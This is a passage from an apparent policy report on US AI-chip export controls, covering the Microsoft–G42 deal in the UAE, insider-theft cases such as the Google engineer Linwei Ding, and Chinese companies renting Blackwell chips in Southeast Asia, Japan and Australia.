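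In their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), the two chairmen objected to moving quickly on an "unprecedented transfer" of sensitive technology without consulting Congress or setting clear rules. They noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing. They also wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to entities working to evade American sanctions and export controls. This was their most serious charge, but they described these entities only as linked to China and gave no example or source.

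They asked for the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, army and state. The review was to cover the risk that hardware or "so-called intangibles", such as research and engineering advances, would reach China through the partnership. They wanted the committees to see the results before Microsoft transferred any technology, services or research to G42. They also asked for a briefing on the intelligence and the planned safeguards before the deal entered its second phase.

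Neither chairman asked the administration to forbid the deal. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) said that it "could be very positive for America", while warning that it might open a backdoor to China. The chairmen wanted the intelligence review to come before the transfer of technology. This was reasonable for model weights, which nobody can take back once they are shared. The letter also covered ordinary cloud services, where the demand is harder to justify because Microsoft can cut them off.

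Quartz, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, wrote that some Pentagon officials worried that G42 would not fully cut its ties with China.

It isn't clear whether Washington held back the chips until the assessment was done. Semafor reported in September 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that Washington had approved a sale to G42 earlier that year, including a sizeable order of H100s. CSIS refers to a reported approval in late 2024 for a facility that Microsoft operated. The two accounts may describe the same licence or different ones. The chairmen had asked for the assessment to go to their committees, so it may exist without having been made public.

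### What the CSIS delegation could check

The best outside account of the safeguards comes from the delegation of American technology and security scholars who visited the UAE in October 2024. The four members who wrote it came from CSIS, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. RAND paid for its own members to travel, and the Emirati government paid for some of the others. The Emirati embassy in Washington suggested some of the meetings, which the delegation was free to decline.

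They toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. Going by the delegation's figures for two other sites, a building of that size could power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. G42 also gave them documents that listed its controls:

- ordinary data-centre security, including staff, campus and computer security;
- the conditions of American export licences, including limits on dealing with companies on the Entity List;
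- more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures published by the American standards agency NIST, which G42 said it had adopted voluntarily;
- stricter checks on customers, particularly those who train frontier models.

The first three mostly protect the building, the hardware and the computer systems. Only the customer checks directly address the risk of a Chinese company renting computing time through a front firm, and a visitor can't see these checks by walking through a server hall. To test them, someone would have to trace who owns each customer and compare its declared purpose with its actual use of the chips.

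The delegation said it could not fully verify G42's claims about its wider security. What its members saw looked plausible and consistent with normal industry practice, but they lacked the technical detail to judge how well G42 had implemented the controls. The number of controls does not show this, because two companies can both require staff to use separate administrator accounts while only one of them checks the logs. The delegation also saw only one of Khazna's data centres, which reportedly numbered 24 and had 360 megawatts of capacity in total. That site was built for Microsoft and was probably among the better protected.

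A G42 executive complained to the delegation that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that the company was losing customers to less strict competitors. This is modest evidence that G42 applied the controls, since customers rarely leave over rules that are not enforced. But the executive also wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on companies around the world, which was a reason to stress the cost.

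Semafor's sources described further measures, including a ban on Chinese nationals working at the data centres. Monitoring equipment tracks computing use in real time, so a sudden rise might reveal that a customer is training a very large model. G42 had also hired contractors that work for the US Department of Defense to look for gaps in its defences by attacking them. This is much better evidence than a tour, but the contractors worked for G42, and the article did not give their results.

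Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, built software on top of Microsoft's encryption technology so that foreign governments cannot read Emirati data stored on Azure. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand the data over, Microsoft would have to comply, but the data would be unreadable. The UAE wants this protection for its citizens' DNA records, among other things. The same encryption could make monitoring harder by limiting what Microsoft can see of a customer's work. Microsoft could still measure how much computing power the customer used, but it would have less evidence of what the computing was for.

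### Would Huawei have taken the market?

Supporters of the deal argued that the UAE would build AI infrastructure with or without American help. If Washington refused, they said, Huawei would supply it, and China would gain the business and influence that Microsoft gave up. An Emirati official told the CSIS delegation that Chinese technology was inferior but that the country had to get advanced technology from somewhere. Smith wrote in January 2025 that whoever moved fastest would probably win the contest for influence, because users of a technology attract more users. On this view, a long review in Washington weakens the American position. Lim reported that the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" wherever the United States had a strong military or economic presence.

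They applied the argument to Africa as well. "If the U.S. has the chance to win over Africa", one Microsoft executive told the delegation, "it's because of what we're doing here." The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had already built surveillance and "smart city" systems in Africa, while the UAE had committed $97 billion to the continent in 2022 and 2023, three times as much as China. Microsoft and G42 planned to invest an initial $1 billion in Kenya, including a data centre that would run Azure.

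Huawei certainly wanted the business. In October 2024 it was a top-level sponsor of GITEX, Dubai's large technology fair, though this does not show that it could deliver. A senior Microsoft representative said Huawei was exploiting Washington's slow licensing "to the extreme", but Microsoft was applying for those licences at the time and had an interest in faster approval. An Emirati foreign ministry official also spoke of heavy Chinese pressure.

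Whether Huawei could deliver depended on what the UAE wanted to buy. It was already supplying telecoms networks. Chinese companies could also supply strong models, such as Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in late 2024 and whose weights anyone can download. A customer in Abu Dhabi could run such a model on American chips, so a Microsoft data centre doesn't keep Chinese models out of the country.

China would probably struggle to supply chips in large numbers because it has a shortage of its own. Khazna was building three data centres for Microsoft with a total capacity of 160 megawatts, enough for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s according to CSIS's estimates for each site. G42's executives hoped eventually to have about 5 gigawatts in the UAE, enough for at least 2.5 million H100s at the same ratio. Chinese output may have grown since the delegation's visit, but the rush for Nvidia capacity abroad in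 November 2026 suggests that Chinese chipmakers still had little to spare for Abu Dhabi.

The threat of Huawei is therefore strongest for networks, ordinary cloud services and small AI projects, and much weaker for the giant data centres, where a leak of computing power would also be largest.

Washington could have approved only part of the deal, by allowing the cloud services but refusing the weights, or by licensing only older chips. A senior G42 executive told the delegation that he supported a version of the second option, in which the United States would keep the newest chips to itself for a period such as six months. Turning down Microsoft's deal would not have left Huawei as the only bidder either, because other American suppliers were available. Amazon announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with the Emirati telecoms company e& in October 2024.

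### How hard would it be to leave?

Another argument for the deal is that Washington could use the UAE's dependence on American AI to insist on good behaviour. Microsoft officials said that once the UAE ran its AI on American systems, switching to Chinese ones would be so costly that the country would be "locked" in.

CSIS was sceptical, because large AI companies have enough engineers to move. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already used several cloud providers and had begun to use Amazon's own chips. G42 was preparing to do something similar. It was the largest customer of the American chip company Cerebras, had a new partnership with Qualcomm, another American chip company, and was writing software so that its customers would not have to consider which chips they were using. Cerebras and Qualcomm are also subject to American export controls, so this diversification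 has so far reduced G42's dependence on Nvidia and Microsoft more than its dependence on the United States. But software that hides the differences between chips could make it easier to add Chinese ones later.

Moving would be harder for government offices and banks, which would have to replace the programs their staff and records depend on as well as the chips. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, agreed to move its data centre to Azure. By July 2026 Microsoft's Copilot assistant was on the computers of 35,000 Abu Dhabi government employees, according to Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026). A G42 subsidiary was building AI agents to work with Copilot on tasks such as purchasing, as part of a government plan to automate at least half of the public sector's work.

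The dependence is real and probably growing, but it may provide less leverage than it seems to. Cutting off a friendly government's office software would be an extreme step, and Emirati officials may doubt that Washington would take it because of a suspicious customer or a late report. It would also hurt Microsoft, which has billions of dollars invested in the country. The prospect of more chips has a better record as leverage. G42 removed its Huawei equipment while it was seeking American chips, before Microsoft's services had spread through the Emirati government.

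The UAE is also trying to become less dependent. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to its president, said at GITEX that the country was building its own AI platforms, "something that we control, we own". Emirati business people privately told the delegation that they used American models at work and that the local ones performed poorly.

### Licences and chips since 2025

Microsoft (2025) reported in November 2025 that, under licences from the Biden administration, it had built up computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, using a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had allowed it in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, using Nvidia's newer GB300s.

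The new licences would bring the total to the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, nearly four times the earlier capacity. The Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that the new licences covered more than 60,000 chips, but each GB300 does the work of several A100s, so the number of processors must be much smaller. Washington had so far licensed well under the capacity of the three data centres Microsoft and G42 planned, which would hold 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, a faster chip than the A100.

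But Washington had also licensed some of the best chips available, although Trump had said that these would stay in the United States. In an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Smith said that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE. G42's own applications were still pending. This is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report a year earlier that Washington had approved a sale to G42, unless the first approval was for chips in a Microsoft facility or G42 was now applying for newer ones.

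Microsoft said it was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers, as well as its own. To run these models on servers in the UAE, it has to keep their weights there, at least while the models are running. The second phase that Smith had described as possible in 2024 was therefore happening in one sense, since American companies' weights were in the country. But nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it gave them to G42. Microsoft also did not say whether it had built the inner vault or could now encrypt weights during use.

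The company wrote that the September licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which it did not describe. It also said it had used industry practice and auditing standards to build a strong system for complying with the 2024 agreement. Both claims may well be true, but they come from the company whose conduct is in question, and it published no audit results with them.

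Microsoft has kept expanding its plans in the Gulf. It put its spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including its stake in G42. In November 2025 the two companies announced another 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which Khazna would build and begin to open before the end of 2026, according to Zawya. In September 2026 Smith told Reuters that Microsoft would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, adding to the plans it had made before the war with Iran. He gave no figures by country, partly for security reasons. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called the investment small compared with global spending on AI but a vote of confidence in the region.

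By then Washington had given up much of its control over individual shipments. Since July 2026, G42, Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon and Apple, have been among the companies that can receive AI chips there without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Officials can no longer count on having a pending licence application to use as leverage with G42, as they could when they wanted the Huawei servers removed.

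## Engineers and researchers with ties to China

Microsoft's contract with G42 binds companies, but individual engineers run the servers. Some engineers and researchers in the Gulf are Chinese citizens or have worked in China. Critics fear that these people could copy files for a Chinese employer or the Chinese state. They could also move to a Chinese company and use what they have learned.

### What each job gives access to

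| Role | What the person can usually see or copy | What the person can learn without copying anything |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (system administrator) | Almost everything on the servers they control, sometimes including weights in readable form | How to divide work among thousands of chips and recover when some fail |
| Maintenance engineer | Hardware, drives and fault reports, and sometimes system software over a network | How to connect and cool the machines, and which parts break |
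| Researcher | Their project's code, data and results, and any models or documents the employer shares | Which training methods work and which waste months |
| Cloud customer | Their own files and the answers a model gives them, but not other customers' files unless the separation between them fails | How good the model is and roughly how much compute a job needs |

A thief has to copy a file to steal a model's weights, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but engineers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. For example, a long training run may keep stalling because one network link in several thousand is slow. An engineer who has spent a year tracking down such faults will find the next one quickly, for any employer. A company in Shenzhen can get that skill by hiring the engineer, without any security system recording the transfer.

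### When showing someone technology counts as an export

American export law covers some transfers of technology to foreign employees. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States has made a deemed export to that person's country. If a company in Abu Dhabi releases it to an employee from a third country, that is a deemed reexport. Either can require a licence, even if the release is only a conversation between colleagues in the same office.

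Someone can release controlled technology by speaking, writing or letting another person inspect an item closely enough to learn the technology. Handing over a password that opens controlled files can also count as a release. Letting a visitor walk past a rack of servers normally doesn't, because the visitor learns no controlled technology.

The law classifies people by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, not their birthplace. A Chinese engineer on an ordinary Emirati work visa counts as Chinese, but one who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, counts as Emirati.

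The rules on deemed exports and reexports restrict less of what people can share than their name suggests. They apply to information about chips, so letting someone use a chip is not a deemed reexport. The controls on chip technology mainly cover how to design and manufacture chips, and largely exclude ordinary skill in running a data centre. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it left deemed exports and reexports out of the new licence requirement for advanced-chip technology, although older controls on processor design can still apply.

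The deemed-reexport rules are a poor tool for stopping an administrator from copying model weights for a Chinese colleague, though doing so may well be theft. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but the Commerce Department rescinded it before companies had to comply.

The US loosened the rules for Emirati staff in July 2026, when it moved the UAE to a favoured country group. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), companies can now use a broad licence exception for deemed exports and reexports to UAE nationals, if they meet its conditions. The exception does not cover Chinese citizens on the same staff.

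### KAUST and its Chinese researchers

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's leading research university, had ordered a supercomputer called Shaheen III with thousands of Nvidia chips. *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and Liu, October 2023) reported that people at the university feared Washington would block the chips because of its work with Chinese researchers. The article described no leak.

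Attention focused on AceGPT, an Arabic-language model. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, had launched it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus and a research institute in the same city. KAUST replied that this was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer. That addresses the concern about chips but not about know-how, since people who build a model together learn from each other wherever it runs.

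By KAUST's own figures, a fifth of its students and about a third of its postdoctoral researchers were Chinese, but only 9 per cent of its faculty were. One staff member told the newspaper that Chinese universities supplied cheaper interns and students for routine work such as testing GPUs and sifting data. But KAUST said that only its own system administrator and teams from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American supplier, would have access to Shaheen III's hardware and system software.

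A year later the university's new president, Edward Byrne, signalled that it would cut its ties with China if they endangered its supply of American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), then in force, still admitted organisations and citizens from a long list of countries, including China, to Shaheen III's ordinary processors and to a smaller cluster called Ibex, subject to the terms of American export licences. The university banned military and intelligence work and checked users against the US government's lists of restricted parties. Leaders of projects on Shaheen III had to report their progress at least every three months.

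Such a check finds people and organisations that Washington has already listed, but it would pass a student from an unlisted laboratory that quietly works for the Chinese army. The progress reports help a little, because someone with a false project has to keep producing plausible results.

KAUST took ownership of the 2,800 Nvidia chips in October 2025, under conditions set by BIS, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). Access is restricted while users travel in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to its user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*. Users log in through a virtual desktop, a computer on campus whose screen they see from their own. They have to justify using more than 64 GPUs, about 2 per cent of the total. The travel rule makes it harder to use the chips from Beijing, but it doesn't stop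 someone on campus from learning how to use them and later going home to China.

A transfer was possible at KAUST, but nobody has shown that one happened. BIS evidently found the safeguards good enough to license the chips. The fear of losing the chips also put pressure on the university long before they arrived.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American news organisation, revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department allowed only US citizens with security clearances to handle its most sensitive data. Microsoft therefore paired the foreign engineers with cleared Americans, called "digital escorts", who were supposed to guard against spying and sabotage. The company had begun using escorts about a decade earlier and went on to win government cloud contracts worth billions of dollars.

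Escorts can protect a system only if they can tell a repair from an attack. Many could not, because the engineers they supervised were far more skilled. Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. A command that opens a hidden way into a server may look like routine maintenance to someone who can't read the code.

Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. But a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention the company's operations in China or any foreign engineers, so officials who relied on that plan could not have judged the risk.

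The investigation documented who had access and how weak the supervision was, and found that data was left vulnerable to hacking. A transfer was therefore possible on some of the most sensitive systems the United States has, which is more worrying than the same possibility at a university. The published findings do not show that any data was stolen or transferred.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access" the department's systems. Within weeks, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China on those systems, and the Pentagon planned an audit. In September 2025 the department banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. The rule was narrower than Hegseth's message, since the record-keeping requirement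 implied that foreign engineers elsewhere would still do some of the work.

Microsoft also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for other government agencies. It declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace those in China, or whether it would keep using escorts.

Engineers in China helped to maintain the Defense Department's systems even though those systems were under American control. An inspector who looked only at the staff inside a data centre in Virginia or Abu Dhabi would miss such people. Semafor's sources said in 2024 that G42 barred Chinese nationals from working at its data centres. Such a ban would do little good unless it also covered any supplier's engineers who could log in from Shanghai.

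### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in California in 2019, worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in the company's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how he used that access. It is the prosecution's version of events, but a jury later convicted him of the thefts.

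Google's safeguards included logging file transfers, checking entry badges against the places from which employees logged in, and limiting network access for staff travelling in China. Only employees who needed the documents Ding took for their work could open them, but he was one of those employees. Beginning in May 2022, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Over the following year he uploaded more than 1,000 files.

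That year the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and Ding spent five months in China, where he met investors for the company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company. In November he pitched Zhisuan at an investor event in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The Wire China (2026), which reported from his trial, portrayed him as an engineer who dreamed of becoming an entrepreneur.

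Google noticed a new upload in early December 2023. Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Meanwhile a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there. Google discovered the earlier uploads only on 29 December, 19 months after the first upload, when it had learned of his pitch in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

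He had taken designs for Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The indictment doesn't list model weights among the stolen secrets. A document from his company, Zhisuan, cited its experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The files would have helped with that, but so would his years at Google. He could have offered that experience to investors even if Google had blocked every upload.

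In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China build world-class computing infrastructure, and to Zhisuan's plans to sell to state bodies. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

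In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities (VOA, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

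Ding's theft from Google is proven unless the appeal succeeds, but a transfer to the Chinese state has not been proven. The uploads in the indictment went to his own accounts, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted that he was accused of links to Chinese companies rather than to the government. That distinction matters for the espionage charge but less for export control, because a successful Zhisuan could have sold its computing platform to anyone, including the state.

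All of this happened in California, at a company with far more experience protecting secrets than most data-centre operators in the Gulf. It is good evidence that an insider can defeat ordinary corporate controls for more than a year, but it can't show whether the risk is greater in Abu Dhabi.

### Thin evidence from the Gulf

Very little direct evidence exists about Chinese-linked staff at Gulf AI companies and universities. The KAUST figures count Chinese students and researchers but don't cover what they took back to China. At G42, the public record covers the business careers of a few executives, but not the engineers who run the servers. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an employee in the Gulf passed controlled American AI technology to China.

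An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk went further in *China and the Middle East*, suggesting that work with KAUST and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi could give China a way around the chip controls. The article noted that Eric Xing, a Chinese-born American, led the Abu Dhabi university, but it documented no transfer there. It also wrongly said that Peng Xiao had worked at the Chinese AI firm Yitu, when another G42 executive had, so it is a weak source on employment histories.

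The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Google found Ding's earlier uploads because it kept logs and had the legal right to search them, and American prosecutors then made the evidence public. An Emirati company that discovered a similar theft might prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, especially while it was asking Washington for chips. An employee who passed on know-how rather than files would leave even less evidence.

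### Is nationality a good test?

The case for screening by nationality starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Experts told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company can hardly refuse a direct request from the security services. Chinese police can't reach someone living in Abu Dhabi, but officials could put pressure on any family still in China. An employer can check a person's nationality much more easily than it can find out whether this has happened.

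Nearly everyone with a Chinese passport is harmless. Suppose a company has 10,000 engineers, 500 of them Chinese citizens, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese engineers would steal secrets, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. These numbers are invented, and the tenfold difference is a generous assumption in favor of screening. The company should expect an average of 0.5 thieves among its Chinese engineers and 0.95 among the others. Dismissing all 500 Chinese engineers would prevent only about a third of the expected thefts, and nearly all of those dismissed would be innocent.

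Even that third is optimistic, because if a company hires no Chinese citizens, China can recruit somebody else with money, flattery or blackmail. Citizenship of a friendly country is no guarantee either. The former American intelligence officials who worked for DarkMatter, the Emirati surveillance firm, used skills they had learned working for their own government to serve a foreign one.

Screening would also deprive the Gulf of a lot of talent. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a workforce report estimating that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. The UAE has to recruit abroad, and China trains a great many engineers. Those the UAE turns away may take their skills to Chinese companies, which is the outcome the rule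 was meant to prevent.

Refusing someone a job because of what their government might demand is also unfair. A rule based on birthplace or ethnicity would be worse, because it would apply to Americans such as Xing, whom export law does not treat as Chinese.

The argument for a nationality rule is strongest for a handful of posts, such as those that give someone the ability to copy a frontier model's weights. Few people would lose a job, and a single theft could do irreversible damage. Even for these posts, the rule needs other safeguards alongside it. Microsoft introduced its escorts to satisfy the Pentagon's citizenship requirement, but although the escorts met that requirement, they often could not understand the work they supervised.

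A restriction based on location is easier to defend, because anyone who logs in from Beijing, whatever their passport, is within reach of the Chinese police and using a network the state can control. The Pentagon's ban on staff based in China and KAUST's travel rule both take this approach.

An employer can also look at a person's actual ties, as the EAR already allow in some cases. A foreign company that may lawfully hold controlled technology can, under certain conditions, share it with permanent employees from third countries after screening them for substantive contacts with embargoed countries. These contacts include continuing business relationships there, regular travel and a salary from that country. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone. Ding's undisclosed second job, his own company and his long stay in China would all have raised questions under such a test, whereas Google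 could not have distinguished him from an honest Chinese colleague by nationality.

### Limiting what any insider can do

A company can avoid much of the argument about nationality by trusting every insider less. It can start by limiting each engineer's access to what the current task requires, for only as long as the task lasts. Someone replacing a failed drive doesn't need an account that can read customers' files. These limits reduce the number of possible thieves, but they would not have stopped Ding, whose job required many of the documents he took.

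A company can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, such as copying weights out of a secure system. A thief then needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague. The second person must understand the request and be free to refuse it, which many of Microsoft's escorts could not do in practice. In the Gulf, one of the two should answer to an outside company such as Microsoft, because if both worked for G42, its owner could order them to agree.

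Logs of who opened or copied which files deter people who expect to be caught, and they let investigators work out what was taken, as Google's did. But Google had logs of Ding's activity for more than a year before it looked at them closely. Logs protect secrets in time only if someone promptly reviews unusual copying, and the reviewer should not be an administrator whose own actions are in the logs.

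Disclosing outside work is a small burden. A KAUST (2025) form requires researchers to declare, among other things, research agreements that restrict access, nationality or publication. A dishonest person can lie on the form, much as Ding misled Google, but an employer that can prove the lie has a reason to act before it can prove a theft.

Since July 2026 these precautions have depended more on the companies. Just Security pointed out that the UAE's new status removed the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier chip shipments. G42 may keep its staffing rules to reassure American partners, but outsiders would find it harder to tell if the company relaxed them.

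None of these measures can stop an engineer from remembering how a system works. An employer can divide the most valuable knowledge among several teams, though this slows the work, and can pay people well enough that they stay. But an engineer who leaves Abu Dhabi for a job in Shenzhen will still take the experience along, usually without breaking any law.

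## Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent time on American chips in a data centre outside China, without hiring the engineers who run them. Chinese companies have arranged to do this in Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and Australia with thousands of Blackwell chips, which the American government does not let Nvidia sell in China. American law mostly permitted such rentals until November 2026.

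### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. According to a summary by the technology site Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sold the chips in California to Aivres, a company that builds servers around them. Aivres then sold 32 GB200 server racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which bought them after securing INF as a customer. Each GB200 rack holds 72 chips, so the exact total was probably 2,304.

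Inspur, which Washington blacklisted in 2023 for allegedly working on Chinese military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, PC Gamer reported. This minority stake does not make Aivres a company headquartered in China, and lawyers considered the arrangement with INF legal. The racks stayed in Jakarta, and INF received only the use of them. PC Gamer confused renting with smuggling when it wrote that the chips "made their way to China".

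### Malaysia and the suitcases of hard drives

ByteDance was planning a much larger installation in Malaysia, according to another Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed in March 2026. It was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems, which would contain roughly 36,000 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them for research outside China and for its customers around the world. It was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 chips in Indonesia.

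Aolani would own and run the Malaysian hardware, and Nvidia said that ByteDance could legally use it as long as the builders complied with American export rules, according to Tom's Hardware. But Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and it was not clear who would pay to expand that 25-fold. This matters legally because a Malaysian cloud company with a large Chinese customer may buy advanced chips on terms that a company under Chinese ownership may not. The unnamed sources described a plan, so ByteDance may have used fewer chips than the reports suggest.

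In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from another company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The company, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. If each server held eight chips, as such servers usually do, the company had rented about 2,400 chips, roughly as many as INF, though probably older ones.

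Sending 80 terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take 74 days. Carrying the data to Malaysia in suitcases was faster and avoided unusual internet traffic from China that someone might have noticed. The suitcases contained no American technology. Blocking Chinese internet addresses would not have stopped these customers from using a provider's chips, because they were in Malaysia.

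### Tencent's chips in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, reportedly rents Blackwell chips from Datasection, a small Tokyo company that moved into cloud services. Datasection won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent, dealing through a third party.

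Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that Datasection ordered 1,250 servers containing 10,000 B300 chips for a site in Sydney. Datasection described the user only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, the American financial magazine Barron's identified the user as Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection from business dealings in Japan. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia defended the trade, saying that the export rules allow such clouds by design and that winning their business helps to keep American technology in the lead.

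The remaining 5,000 chips were for Osaka. According to an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, a weak source, Datasection agreed to buy them for $272 million, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million. If that contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip per hour. The larger figures, $1.2 billion for 15,000 chips over three years, work out to just over $3, which makes the reposted figures more believable.

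Renting out chips can also provide cover for smuggling, because it gives a company a legitimate reason to order thousands of them, some of which could then be diverted. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nobody has proved that it did, but inspectors could test the suspicion by counting its servers.

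### Why renting was legal

Because renting time on a chip is generally not an export, a series of lawful steps could bring INF most of what the export controls are meant to deny it:

1. Nvidia sells the chips to Aivres in California. They have not left the United States, so there is no export.
2. Aivres ships the racks to Jakarta. This is an export, but at the time advanced chips needed a licence only for certain countries and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in places such as China. Indonesia was not one of those countries, and Indosat was not one of those companies.
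3. Indosat switches the servers on and sells time on them, as cloud companies normally do.
4. INF sends in its programs and data and takes out the results. It never receives a chip, so BIS saw nothing to license.

The last step relies on an interpretation that predates the 2022 controls on AI chips. BIS stated in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

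If INF had opened a subsidiary in Jakarta and ordered the same racks for itself, Aivres would have needed a licence and BIS would probably have refused it, even if the racks had been installed in the same building and used for the same work.

BIS tried to narrow the gap in May 2025 with guidance on training AI models for Chinese military uses. It warned suppliers that they may need a licence if they know that a cloud provider will use their chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also applied to Americans who help with such training. The guidance covered some rentals, but only where somebody knew the model's purpose. A general-purpose model can be used to write advertisements and later to summarise intercepted messages, which its developer may not have planned when it rented the chips.

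The guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with ownership instead, confirming the rule on companies with Chinese parents. Exporters had reason to doubt that the rule still applied, because BIS had moved part of it into a broader regulation in January 2025 and then announced that it would not enforce that regulation's new requirements. According to Mondaq, BIS encouraged companies to report past violations but, until further notice, let genuine data-centre operators keep using advanced chips they already had.

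### What 2,300 chips could train

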